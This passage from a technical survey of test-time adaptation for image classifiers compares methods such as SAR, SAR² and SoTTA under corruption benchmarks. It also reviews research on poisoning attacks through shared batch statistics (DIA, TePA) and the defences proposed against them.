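Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on ImageNet-C at the hardest severity, with the images arriving class by class. The table shows percent accuracy, both averaged over all 15 corruptions and for some individual ones.

| Version | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | ResNet-50, fog | ViT, average | ViT, shot noise | ViT, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
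| No adaptation | 30.6 | 17.9 | 33.6 | 29.9 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| Entropy minimisation | 24.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 47.6 | 1.9 | 10.1 |
| With filter | 31.7 | 34.5 | 2.4 | 53.1 | 35.7 | 13.3 |
| With filter and sharpness | 37.0 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 54.5 | 47.6 | 19.7 |
| With filter, sharpness and reset | 37.0 | 33.6 | 49.0 | 58.2 | 47.6 | 49.1 |

Each part raises average accuracy mostly by improving results on a few corruptions where the model would otherwise fail. On the ResNet, the filter raised the average by 7.1 points, about 6.4 of which came from the three kinds of noise. It reduced accuracy on glass blur from 8.5% to 3.1%. The sharpness-aware step added 5.3 points, including 3.1 from fog, but changed accuracy by half a point or less on seven of the 15 corruptions. The reset's gain of 3.7 points on the ViT came entirely from snow and frost.

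SAM therefore helps SAR most when the model is close to collapse, whereas in ordinary training it gives small improvements almost everywhere. When all 15 corruptions were mixed in one stream, the sharpness-aware step took the ResNet only from 38.1% to 38.2%. When images arrived one at a time, it added 1.6 points on the ResNet and 5.2 on the ViT.

None of the three named parts explains one gap in the mixed-stream results. TENT scored 13.4% with the ResNet in the main comparison, but plain entropy minimisation scored 33.5% on the same kind of stream in the ablation. The most likely reason is that the ablation's baseline already freezes the last group of layers, as SAR does. If so, freezing those layers accounts for about 20 of the 25 points between TENT and SAR on this stream, and the filter adds most of the rest.

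The radius of the ball, ρ, mattered less than in the experiments with wrong labels. On shot noise with the ViT, accuracy was 40.3% with ρ = 0.01 and stayed between 47.2% and 47.7% for ρ from 0.03 to 0.1.

SAR's accuracy in the three difficult streams, again at the hardest severity, compares with that of earlier methods as follows.

| Stream | Network | No adaptation | TENT | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
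| Class by class | ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Class by class | ViT | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| One image at a time | ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6 | 21.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| One image at a time | ViT | 29.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| Mixed corruptions | ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Mixed corruptions | ViT | 29.9 | 16.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 |

SAR scored best in five of the six cases. EATA scored best in the other, but it needs about 2,000 images from the original distribution, while SAR needs none. SAR's gains were smaller on less artificial shifts, at least for the ResNet. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, SAR raised the ResNet's accuracy from 40.8% to 42.9% and the ViT's from 43.1% to 52.0% when images arrived class by class.

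The comparison has no SAR results for networks with batch norm. Niu and colleagues considered batch norm the main obstacle to stable adaptation and recommended other normalisation layers, so SAR's results under natural shift reflect both the method and the use of a suitable network.

### Failures without an attacker

SAR's average accuracy of 37.2% includes two serious failures. On snow, the unadapted ResNet classified 40.4% of images correctly, and SAR reduced this to 23.9%. On elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the image, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 7.1%. In both cases the operator would have done better not to adapt the model, even though nobody had tampered with the stream.

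Both failures occurred at severity 5 with images arriving class by class. At severity 3, SAR beat the unadapted ResNet on every corruption except frost, where it was half a point behind. The corruptions on which SAR fails also depend on the stream. With images arriving one at a time, SAR did better than the unadapted ResNet on snow, at 44.9%, but worse on fog, at 25.7% compared with 33.6%. An operator can't tell in advance where SAR will fail. Results can also vary between runs of the same test, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points for the ResNet on snow and over 7 points for the ViT on snow and on shot noise.

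The reset did not prevent the two failures. In the ablation, the ResNet's accuracy on elastic distortion was 9.2% both with and without it. When Niu and colleagues gave TENT the same reset, TENT reached 24.3% on snow and 13.5% on elastic distortion, the latter almost twice SAR's score in the main comparison. A plausible explanation is that TENT collapses completely, which drops its entropy below 0.2 and triggers the reset, while SAR slows the decline, so the model can remain wrong without its entropy ever falling that low.

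SAR did worse on the ResNet when streams were longer. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the 15 corruptions one after another, class by class, without restoring the source model in between. SAR averaged 27.4% on the ResNet, below the unadapted model's 30.6%. It fell to 3.0% on zoom blur, recovered to 70.6% on brightness and fell again to 0.9% on pixelated images. On the ViT it stayed stable and averaged 60.9%, so the choice of network can matter more than the choice of adaptation method.

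### Warning signs inside the network

*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR with an analysis of what changes inside the network before it collapses. The last hidden layer turns each image into a vector of D features, and the classifier converts these features into class scores. The 2025 paper tracks two quantities over a batch:

Redundancy: R = Σ C(i, j)² / (D − 1), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

Inequity: I = ln K − H(p′)

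C(i, j) is the correlation between features i and j, and K is the number of classes. The probabilities p′ are the classifier's output for the average feature vector of the batch. If the classifier is not biased towards any class, it should give every class equal probability for an average over many classes, and inequity is zero. If it gives all the probability to a single class, inequity reaches ln K, which is 6.9 for ImageNet.

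In the run that collapsed, inequity rose increasingly fast from early on, while redundancy stayed stable until the collapse and then jumped. In the run that worked, both stayed within a stable range. Niu and colleagues also now describe the gradient curve differently, as rising continually before the collapse, which suggests that the damage builds up over many updates. The 2023 paper had emphasised individual noisy images.

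The extended method, SAR², penalises both quantities. When a stream arrives class by class, penalising each batch directly would wrongly push images of the same class apart. SAR² therefore stores a running average of the features for each predicted class and applies the penalties to these averages, including those of classes missing from the current batch. It uses the sharpness-aware step for both the penalties and the entropy.

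SAR² fixed the failures described above. With images arriving class by class, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 56.1% on snow and from 7.1% to 54.0% on elastic distortion, and its average rose from 37.2% to 51.7%. On the long stream without resets, the average rose from 27.4% to 49.3%. SAR² was slower, taking 226 seconds on a benchmark that SAR finished in 115. It also used learning rates four to five times higher, so some of the gain may come from faster learning, although SAR might not have stayed stable at those rates.

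Other results in the same paper raise doubts about how much flatness matters. Adding only the inequity penalty to TENT, with no sharpness-aware step, raised the ResNet's accuracy from 25.1% to 48.9% on an ordinary shuffled stream and reduced its expected calibration error from 48.7% to 7.5%.

In another test, the researchers spent six steps reducing redundancy and inequity before running each method on Gaussian noise, with the data arriving class by class. This preparation raised TENT's accuracy from 2.6% to 33.5%, almost matching the 33.7% SAR achieved without it. SAR improved to 38.4% with the preparation. Flat minima are therefore one way to keep entropy minimisation from collapsing, but on this corruption a better starting point helped nearly as much.

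### Does one step find the worst nearby weights?

SAR inherits SAM's approximations, including the assumption that a single uphill step leads to the worst point in the ball. Foret and colleagues tested this by taking several smaller steps towards the maximum. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10, the sharpness estimate rose from 0.17 with one step to 2.26 with five, but test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, extra steps reduced test error slightly, from 16.72% to 16.60%.

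Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined why a crude approximation works so well and why a more careful one often doesn't help. They pointed out that SAM computes a gradient at an uphill point and applies it at the original weights. Nothing guarantees that this gradient is useful there, and one from a very distant point would not be. They plotted the loss around the weights during training and found that the gradient from the uphill point usually points toward the local maximum better than the original gradient does, though often not accurately.

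The valley from the earlier example illustrates both halves of this finding. At (1, 0.1), the single uphill step reaches a loss of 1.6263, almost the maximum in the ball, which is 1.6267. At (1, 0.001), the weights lie almost at the bottom of the steep direction, so the gradient, (1, 0.1), runs mostly along the flat one. An uphill step of 0.05 raises the loss from 0.500 to 0.553. A step of the same length from the same starting point in SAM's direction, which is the gradient at the uphill point, raises it to 0.578. The true maximum in the ball is 0.635, and it lies mostly along the steep direction.

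More uphill steps can make the direction worse. The path may curve, so the final gradient is measured at a point that no longer lies in a straight line from the original weights. Chen and Zhou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the same total radius divided between the steps, and got 80.93% accuracy with one step, 80.91% with two and 80.65% with four.

Their alternative, XSAM, searches for the maximum directly. It measures the loss in 20 to 40 directions within the plane defined by the uphill step and the gradient at its end, then moves the weights away from the worst direction. In the single-step comparison, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.93% to 81.24%, while SAM's advantage over ordinary training was 2.4 points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 improved from 77.04% to 77.22%. Although the approximation is often inaccurate, correcting it brings only a small gain in average accuracy.

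These experiments used supervised training, so they don't establish how much the inaccuracy harms an adapting model. XSAM keeps its overhead low by searching only once per epoch, since the best direction relative to the two gradients changes slowly in ordinary training. A test stream usually allows a single pass, and SAR may compute its gradients from only 16 or so images in a batch, so the search would probably have to run much more often. A small loss in average accuracy is also weak evidence about the worst case. If a steep direction has almost no gradient at the current weights, as at (1, 0.001), SAR's uphill step barely moves along it, and a later update in that direction can still do more damage than the measured sharpness suggests.

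## 2023: attacks through the shared test batch

RPL and SAR both change how a model learns from its test images. In 2023, Wu and colleagues showed that malicious samples can change the predictions for other people's images in the same batch even if the model learns nothing from them.

One image can affect another through the recomputed batch-norm statistics and through the update of the affine parameters. The shift in the statistics usually ends with the batch, because the next batch has its own statistics, but the parameter update carries over to later batches.

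### How one image changes another's activations

Suppose that the benign activations in one channel have mean 0 and variance 1. In a batch of benign images, batch norm leaves an activation of 1 unchanged. Now an attacker supplies 20% of the batch, with images whose activation in this channel is 5. The batch mean becomes

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1

The average of the squared activations is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.8, so the variance is 5.8 − 1² = 4.8 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Batch norm now turns the benign activation of 1 into (1 − 1) / 2.2 = 0, although the image that produced it is unchanged.

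Many networks follow batch norm with a function that replaces negative values with zero. If the benign activations follow a normal distribution, and the layer's scale is 1 and its offset 0, this function sets half of them to zero when there is no attack. In the attacked batch it sets every benign activation below 1 to zero, about 84% of them. The next batch-norm layer (a ResNet-50 has 53 in total) therefore receives a different input, and the attacker can distort its statistics as well.

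An attacker can't set activations directly, only pixels, and so needs to know how much each malicious activation matters. Let x̂ be the rescaled activation of the victim's image and â that of a malicious image. If the layer averages over n activations with standard deviation σ, a small increase in the malicious activation a, before rescaling, changes x̂ at the rate

∂x̂/∂a = −(1 + x̂ â) / (nσ)

Wu and colleagues derived this result for a single layer, but their printed version has a minus sign where there should be a plus. With n = 200, σ = 1, x̂ = 1 and â = 2, the rate is −0.015, so one activation has little influence. But an attacker controls many activations across many channels and layers. When the victim activation is above the mean, a malicious activation also has more influence the further it is above the mean.

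In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proved that a single malicious value can move a mean arbitrarily far, and proposed using the median instead. In practice, limits on pixel values also limit the activations, which is one reason an attacker usually needs several images.

Neither the adaptation loss nor the optimiser appears in the formula, so replacing entropy with RPL's loss or adding a sharpness-aware step doesn't prevent attacks by this route. An entropy filter doesn't prevent them either. It selects which images contribute to the update, but the network must process the whole batch before it can compute any entropies, and by then every image has contributed to the statistics.

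The group-norm and layer-norm networks that Niu and colleagues recommended for SAR are immune to attacks through batch statistics because they do not use them, but an attacker can still target their parameter update.

An operator who already has a batch-norm network can't simply go back to the training statistics. When Wu and colleagues tried this and updated only the affine parameters, every adaptation method lost its advantage and accuracy fell by roughly 15% to 50% across the benchmarks. A 2026 attack by Nguyen and Nguyen still relied on the influence that images in a batch have on one another.

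### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues named their attack the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). In its targeted version, the attacker wants the model to give one benign image a specific wrong label. The model recomputes its statistics from the whole batch, so DIA adjusts the pixels of the malicious images by gradient descent until the model gives the target that label. The attacker has white-box access and can see the benign images in the batch.

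Each trial used one batch of 200 images, with a target and a wrong label picked at random. Wu and colleagues ran 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C, all at severity 3. The models updated before they predicted. The table shows attack success rates in percent. "Statistics only" means the model recomputed its batch-norm statistics but didn't update any parameters.

| Benchmark | Malicious samples | Statistics only | TENT | Hard pseudo-labels | RPL | Conjugate pseudo-labels |
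|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.5 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7 | 72.8 | 87.3 | 82.9 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 | 75.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 | 57.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
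| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

RPL did not consistently protect against DIA. With 40 malicious samples on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 86.9% of trials against RPL and 83.9% against TENT, a difference that could be due to chance. With 20 on CIFAR-100-C, RPL was clearly worse than TENT. RPL did better with five on ImageNet-C, where the attack succeeded in 66.4% of trials, compared with 75.7% for TENT. With ten, the attack succeeded against RPL in 96.0% of trials.

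It is also doubtful that the noise-tolerant loss produced RPL's advantage on ImageNet-C. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, conjugate pseudo-labels without temperature scaling give the same loss as TENT, and Wu and colleagues used no temperature scaling. Yet the two methods' results with five samples differ by almost 18 points. If this classifier was trained with cross-entropy, as is usual, that gap must come from other differences between the implementations, and the nine-point gap between RPL and TENT could have a similar cause.

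In most experiments, DIA optimised the malicious images without simulating the parameter update. Wu and colleagues also tried simulating it, which took about ten times as long and changed the success rate against RPL by less than three points. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which adaptation method is running, because manipulating the batch-norm statistics is enough for the attack to work.

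Larger updates made the attack harder. With a learning rate five times higher, DIA's success against RPL on ImageNet-C fell from 66.4% to 45.3% with five malicious samples, and from 96.0% to 82.1% with ten. With 20, it still succeeded every time. Taking five update steps per batch had a similar effect, probably because in both cases the model moves further from the one the attacker prepared the images for. This is weak protection, because an attacker could simulate the larger update too, and Wu and colleagues compared the two versions of DIA only at the default settings. The higher learning rate also reduced accuracy on benign images by about four percentage points.

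Entropy filtering had mixed results as a defence. Wu and colleagues tested DIA on ETA, a version of EATA without the penalty on forgetting. With five malicious samples on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in 41.3% of trials against ETA, compared with 75.7% against TENT, but with 20 samples its success rate against ETA rose to 99.5%. With 40 malicious samples on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded more often against ETA (89.9%) than against TENT (83.9%).

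### What makes the attack easier or harder

DIA works better when the model is already uncertain, which is also when the model most needs adaptation. Wu and colleagues found that success rose with the severity of the corruption. Brightness was the hardest corruption type to attack, and it is also the one on which models are most accurate. With five malicious samples on ImageNet-C, DIA succeeded against RPL in 40% of the brightness trials and 88% of the contrast trials, although each figure comes from only 25 trials.

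DIA's success rate against RPL also depended on the network. With 40 malicious samples on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 67.5% of trials on a VGG-19, which has 16 batch-norm layers, and in 91.2% on a WideResNet with 25. With only ten malicious samples, it succeeded more often on the VGG-19 (33.1%) than on the WideResNet (15.7%). Wu and colleagues concluded that extra batch-norm layers increase the risk only when the attacker controls enough of the batch.

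An indiscriminate version of DIA tries to raise the error on all benign images in the batch. With 20 malicious samples on ImageNet-C, it raised RPL's error by 24.6 points to 67.5%, and TENT's by 29.6 points to 75.0%. With 40 on CIFAR-10-C, it raised RPL's error by 17.2 points and TENT's by 16.5. RPL again did better than TENT on ImageNet-C and slightly worse on CIFAR-10-C. On both benchmarks, the attack reduced RPL's accuracy by far more than RPL's loss function had ever improved it over entropy minimisation.

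Malicious images can look suspicious if the attacker can change pixels without limit. When Wu and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 8/255, the attack needed more malicious images, but it still approached 100% success on ImageNet-C with 32 of them in a batch of 200. They also disguised the attack as weather by optimising the snowflakes or fog added to clean photographs. With 20 such images in a batch of genuinely snowy or foggy ones, the attack succeeded against RPL in 68% of snow trials and 76% of fog trials.

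Monitoring the other predictions in the batch may not help either. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious samples, an attack with an added term to preserve the predictions for other benign images kept their accuracy within about two points of normal and still succeeded in more than 75% of trials. This test used recomputed statistics without parameter updates.

The main reason for caution about these numbers is that the attacker had access to other users' images. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this access might be difficult to get in practice, and suggested that images from the internet could replace the private ones.

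### Poisoning through a surrogate model

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, by Cong, He and colleagues, gave the attacker much less information. In their test-time poisoning attack, TePA, the attacker can't see the target model's weights, its outputs or other users' images, but knows which adaptation method the service uses and has images similar to the target model's training data. Nguyen and Nguyen class this as a grey-box attack, although the attacker doesn't have the source model.

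The attacker first trains a substitute for the target, called a surrogate model, and uses it to prepare malicious images, hoping they will also work on the target. In the experiments on RPL and TENT, the surrogate was a VGG-11 and the targets were ResNets. For targets trained on CIFAR-10, the surrogate was trained on separate ImageNet images reduced to the same size. The attack altered images to make the surrogate's predictions as uncertain as possible, within a fairly large perturbation limit of 32/255.

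Cong and colleagues sent these images to the target in batches of 200, then measured its accuracy on 1,000 separate benign images. The model recomputed its batch-norm statistics from those benign images alone, so for RPL and TENT any remaining damage must have come through the affine parameters. TePA tests this route almost in isolation, unlike DIA, which mainly tests attacks through the batch-norm statistics.

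After 40 malicious batches, or 8,000 images, accuracy on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had fallen as follows, in percentage points.

| Test images | TENT | RPL |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, severity 5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Low contrast, severity 5 | 15.2 | 10.1 |

RPL lost about a third less accuracy than TENT. On another network, 40 malicious batches reduced RPL's accuracy on low-contrast images from 81.3% to 68.7%. RPL also gained less from benign images. After 40 benign batches, its accuracy was 64.9% on blurred images and 84.0% on foggy ones, compared with 68.3% and 85.4% for TENT. Cong and colleagues attributed both differences to the narrower range of RPL's loss values, which makes the model react less to both benign and malicious images.

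The attack also happened to suit RPL's defence, because generalised cross-entropy discounts low-probability pseudo-labels and TePA deliberately produced uncertain predictions. Cong and colleagues had designed these images for TENT and reused them against RPL, reasoning that raising the entropy also raises RPL's loss. An attack built around confidently wrong predictions would largely avoid the discount, so this experiment probably makes RPL look more robust than it is.

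A service would rarely receive 40 malicious batches in a row. In a test that mixed malicious and benign images at random, a malicious share of 20% reduced TENT's accuracy by 2.9 points on clean images and by 11.6 on low-contrast ones. Cong and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the malicious share rose for all four methods they attacked, including RPL.

### Recovery after the attack

Benign images that came after TePA's malicious ones gradually restored the model's accuracy. The figures that Cong and colleagues discuss are for DUA, which updates only a running average of batch-norm statistics. On blurred images, DUA reached 66.6% accuracy when 500 benign images followed 50 malicious ones, and 66.2% when they followed 500 malicious ones. When 500 malicious images followed 500 benign ones, accuracy was only 44.4%.

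The most recent images therefore matter most, and a long run of benign images gives little protection. TTT, which adapts by training the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, gained 8.5 points from 5,000 benign images and then lost 22.6 after 100 malicious ones. Recovery is slower. After 20 malicious images, 100 benign ones brought DUA back only to 64.5%.

DUA is a favourable case for recovery because the influence of old images on its running average fades automatically. RPL's affine parameters have no such mechanism, so their recovery depends on later gradients. Cong and colleagues nevertheless describe the trends as broadly similar for all four methods and accept that their attack can't cause permanent damage. An attacker who keeps sending images can still hold accuracy down, and the errors made before recovery may also matter.

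An attack's effect on batch-norm statistics can outlast the batch. In DUA, each new image changes a running average that the model uses for later predictions. Ten images with added random noise reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. The attacker didn't need a surrogate model, because DUA has no loss to manipulate.

### Cleaning the images

Cong and colleagues tested four possible defences against TePA. Three of them process images before the model sees them, by reducing the number of colour levels, resizing and padding at random, or applying JPEG compression. These three are meant to destroy the fine pattern that an attacker has added. All four defences were tested on TTT with foggy images. The team reported similar trends for the other adaptation methods but gave no separate figures for RPL.

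None of the three kinds of processing stopped the attack, and stronger JPEG compression reduced accuracy further. The large budget may be part of the reason. Reducing an image to four bits per colour leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on a scale of 0 to 255. A change of 32 moves a pixel by almost two of these levels, which leaves much of the malicious pattern intact. The operator also cannot tell which images are malicious and so has to process all of them, which removes detail from the benign ones too.

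### Adversarially trained source models

The fourth defence was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the source model on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Cong and colleagues found that 100 malicious images no longer reduced the accuracy of a TTT model trained this way. However, the model was less accurate to begin with, and each pass over the training data took about 13 times as long. Cong and colleagues write in their introduction that none of the four defences was effective, but this understates how well adversarial training worked, at least against the attack they tested.

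Wu and colleagues tried the same idea against DIA, using two public ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained to resist evasion attacks. They reasoned that adversarial training exposes a network to shifted batch-norm statistics, so the network should learn to tolerate them. On ImageNet-C, the robust models reduced the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when the batch contained eight malicious samples. With 32 malicious samples (16% of the batch), DIA still succeeded in more than 70% of trials.

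These tests recomputed statistics without updating parameters. DIA doesn't model parameter updates, so including them could have made the defence look stronger than it was.

Without adaptation, the robust models were about ten points less accurate than the standard model on ImageNet-C, but recomputing the statistics eliminated the difference. With adaptation, the robust models were more accurate than the standard model on CIFAR-10-C but less accurate on CIFAR-100-C.

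Park and colleagues object that adversarial training is impractical because test-time adaptation assumes that the operator can't repeat the training. The objection is fair for a specialised model, such as one trained on private medical scans, but weaker when somebody has already published a robust model for the same task, as in Wu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

### Mixing in training-time statistics

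A test image can't affect the statistics stored during training. Wu and colleagues therefore combined them with those of the current batch:

μ̄ = τμₛ + (1 − τ)μₜ,  σ̄² = τσₛ² + (1 − τ)σₜ²

Here μₛ and σₛ² come from training, μₜ and σₜ² come from the test batch, and τ sets the weight on the training statistics. At τ = 1 the attacker has no influence on the statistics, but the model loses the benefit of recomputing them.

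In the earlier example, suppose that the training mean is 0 and the training variance is 1. With τ = 0.6, the mean in the attacked batch is 0.4 instead of 1, and the variance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 2.52 instead of 4.8. The benign activation of 1 becomes 0.38 instead of 0, so the attack still changes it considerably. The formula treats natural and malicious changes alike, so if fog rather than an attacker had moved the mean, the same mixture would correct only 40% of that shift.

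On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6. At τ = 0.6, with 20 malicious samples per batch, DIA's success rate against the adversarially trained models fell to about 20%. Across the three benchmarks, accuracy was generally highest near τ = 0.5, though seldom by more than about two points, and dropped sharply above 0.7. A moderate weight on the training statistics therefore did little harm to accuracy in these tests.

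Wu and colleagues also looked for the layers where DIA changes the statistics most. In a ResNet-50, the change was small in most of the 53 batch-norm layers but much larger in the last few. They therefore used only training statistics in the final layers and the mixture everywhere else. On ImageNet-C with 20 malicious samples, the combined remedy reduced DIA's success by about 50 points for the standard model and 40 for the robust ones, with a negligible loss of accuracy. With 40 malicious samples, the reduction for the standard model was only about 20 points.

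The operator also has to choose τ and the number of final layers. Wu and colleagues call this an open problem because the best values depend on a shift the operator hasn't yet seen. Park and colleagues describe the same trade-off for running averages, where giving more weight to older statistics limits the influence of malicious images but slows adaptation to real changes.

Park and colleagues later tested a version of the mixture at the highest severity, against a white-box attacker who knew about the defence. With recomputed statistics alone, the targeted attack succeeded in 83.9% of trials on CIFAR-10-C and 97.8% on ImageNet-C. The mixture reduced these figures to 33.9% and 32.2%. The mixture helped much less against the indiscriminate attack. On ImageNet-C, the error on benign images was 66.6% without an attack, 81.5% with one, and 77.3% when the attacked model used the mixture.

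## Late 2023: sharpness plus sample selection as a defence

Mixing in training-time statistics weakens the influence of every image on the batch, benign or malicious. In *SoTTA* (screening-out test-time adaptation), Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead tried to choose which images the model learns from, and used a sharpness-aware step to limit the harm from bad ones that got through. They designed it to handle dust on a camera and objects the model has never seen, as well as images from malicious users, and tested it against DIA.

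### How SoTTA works

SoTTA classifies every incoming image but learns only from a memory that holds 64 images. An image can enter the memory only if the model gives its top class a probability above a threshold, which is 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.66 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.33 on ImageNet-C. The threshold is lower for datasets with more classes because the model spreads its probability across more classes. In a preliminary study, this rule excluded 99.98% of unwanted images, while the entropy filters of EATA and SAR excluded 33.55%.

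The memory also balances the predicted classes. Suppose it holds ten images labelled "cat" and six from each of nine other classes. A new image confidently labelled "dog" replaces a random cat, because cats are the most common class. A new image confidently labelled "cat" also replaces a random cat, so a long run of cats can't displace the other classes. The memory is kept between updates.

After every 64 arriving images, SoTTA computes the batch-norm statistics μ and σ² of the images in memory and adds them to moving averages:

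μ̂ ← (1 − m)μ̂ + mμ,  σ̂² ← (1 − m)σ̂² + mσ²,  with m = 0.2

In the earlier example, an attack moves a channel's mean from 0 to 1 and its variance from 1 to 4.8. If a memory with these statistics follows a clean history, the averaged mean becomes 0.2 and the averaged variance 1.76. A benign activation of 1 then becomes 0.60, whereas it would become 0 with the attacked statistics alone. The protection fades if the attack continues, since ten such updates in a row would move the averages 89% of the way to the attacked values.

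Finally, SoTTA takes one sharpness-aware entropy-minimisation step, like SAR's, on the images in memory. It freezes the last group of layers, as SAR does, but unlike SAR it never resets the model. Gong and colleagues give the step's radius as 0.05 in their main text and 0.5 in their appendix, so it is unclear which value they used.

### The evidence for the sharpness-aware step

Gong and colleagues mixed 10,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 images made of random pixels and tracked the gradient norm of the random images. Under ordinary entropy minimisation, this norm fell rapidly, and so did accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images. With the sharpness-aware step, the norm stayed high and accuracy improved.

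A high gradient norm is a good sign here because the entropy gradient vanishes when the model is certain. A falling norm suggests that the model has learned to classify random pixels confidently, which is useless and changes parameters that it needs to classify benign images.

This evidence concerns accidental noise, and even there the sharpness-aware step improves accuracy only slightly by itself. On the stream with random pixels, the step without SoTTA's selection rules reached 60.5% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for the unadapted model and 80.0% for the full method. Gong and colleagues did not report the same gradient measurement for malicious samples.

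### The test with malicious samples

For the attack test, Gong and colleagues copied every benign image, shuffled the copies into the stream and perturbed them with the indiscriminate version of DIA. This made about half of each batch of 64 malicious, a much larger share than in Wu and colleagues' main experiments.

The perturbations were smaller than the stated limits allowed. On the CIFAR sets, the limit was 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but the attack took only ten steps of size 1/255. If each step changes a pixel by at most the step size, as is usual for such attacks, the total change can't exceed about 0.04. On ImageNet-C, the attack took a single step.

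RoTTA, one of the methods in the comparison, also has a memory but no sharpness-aware step. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) introduced the method for streams whose conditions change over time. Its memory balances the classes and favours recent images with low uncertainty, but has no confidence threshold. RoTTA computes statistics from the memory and uses them to update global averages that start at the training values. A slowly changing teacher network guides the updates.

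The table gives the percent accuracy on the benign images of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Each column after the first adds 10,000 unwanted images to the 10,000 benign ones.

| Method | Benign only | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | DIA | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
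| TENT | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 52.1 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 70.9 | 36.0 |
| SAR | 78.3 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| RoTTA | 75.5 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| SoTTA | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 80.0 |

SoTTA is clearly better than its predecessors on messy streams in this comparison. It has the highest accuracy in every column except the first, where EATA is 0.2 points ahead. It is also the most accurate under attack on the other two benchmarks, with 61.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C.

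SAR barely adapted in this test, so its result is weak evidence that a sharpness-aware step alone is no defence. Its accuracy under attack was almost the same as that of recomputed statistics, and on ten of the 15 corruptions the two matched to a tenth of a point both with and without the attack. A likely cause is SAR's reset, which triggers when entropy falls below 0.2. Niu and colleagues used that threshold for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a model with ten classes can easily be that certain while working well. SAR would then keep discarding what it had just learned.

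The other benchmarks are a better test because SAR did learn on them. On CIFAR-100-C, the attack reduced SAR's accuracy from 57.3% to 34.4%, a loss of 22.9 points, compared with 24.5 points for recomputed statistics. On ImageNet-C, the losses were 9.3 and 9.7 points. A sharpness-aware step therefore gave almost no protection when the method still took its statistics from the attacked batch.

RoTTA lost no accuracy on any of the three benchmarks, even without a sharpness-aware step. It was less accurate than SoTTA, but this was also true on the benign stream, where RoTTA did worse than recomputed statistics on CIFAR-10-C.

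### Did the attack reach the memory?

SoTTA was more accurate with the attack than without it, by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, 1.4 on CIFAR-100-C and 1.3 on ImageNet-C. RoTTA also gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points. The attack was meant to reduce accuracy, so these gains suggest that it did not work against either method.

The likely explanation is how Gong and colleagues made the malicious samples. Each one was a copy of a benign test image, with the same corruption and a small perturbation. If the perturbation did no harm, the attacker had doubled the useful data, which gave the model about 312 updates instead of 156.

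There is also good reason to think the perturbation did little harm. DIA adjusts malicious images to distort the statistics of their batch, but SoTTA and RoTTA normalise with moving averages computed from a memory, which can contain different images from the current batch. Gong and colleagues write that they crafted the perturbations to raise the error on benign samples "within the same batch". They do not specify which weights or statistics they used for methods with a memory, or describe any attempt to simulate the memory, the threshold or the averages. The attack therefore probably targeted the current batch's statistics, which these methods largely avoid using.

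Gong and colleagues did not report a run of SoTTA on the same 20,000 images without the perturbations, which would have been a useful control. SoTTA might have scored well above 84.5% with the clean copies, in which case the attack did some damage that the extra data concealed.

Gong and colleagues tested whether a separate detector could remove the malicious images. ODIN, an established method for spotting inputs unlike the training data, raised TENT's accuracy under attack only from 69.0% to 69.1%. They had even used labelled test images to choose its threshold, which a real operator couldn't do. This is unsurprising, since slightly altered copies of benign images look much like the originals.

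### What the ablation can separate

The strongest evidence for the sharpness-aware step comes from versions of SoTTA with parts removed. The table again gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Version | Benign only | DIA | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold and class balance | 69.8 | 40.9 | 58.9 |
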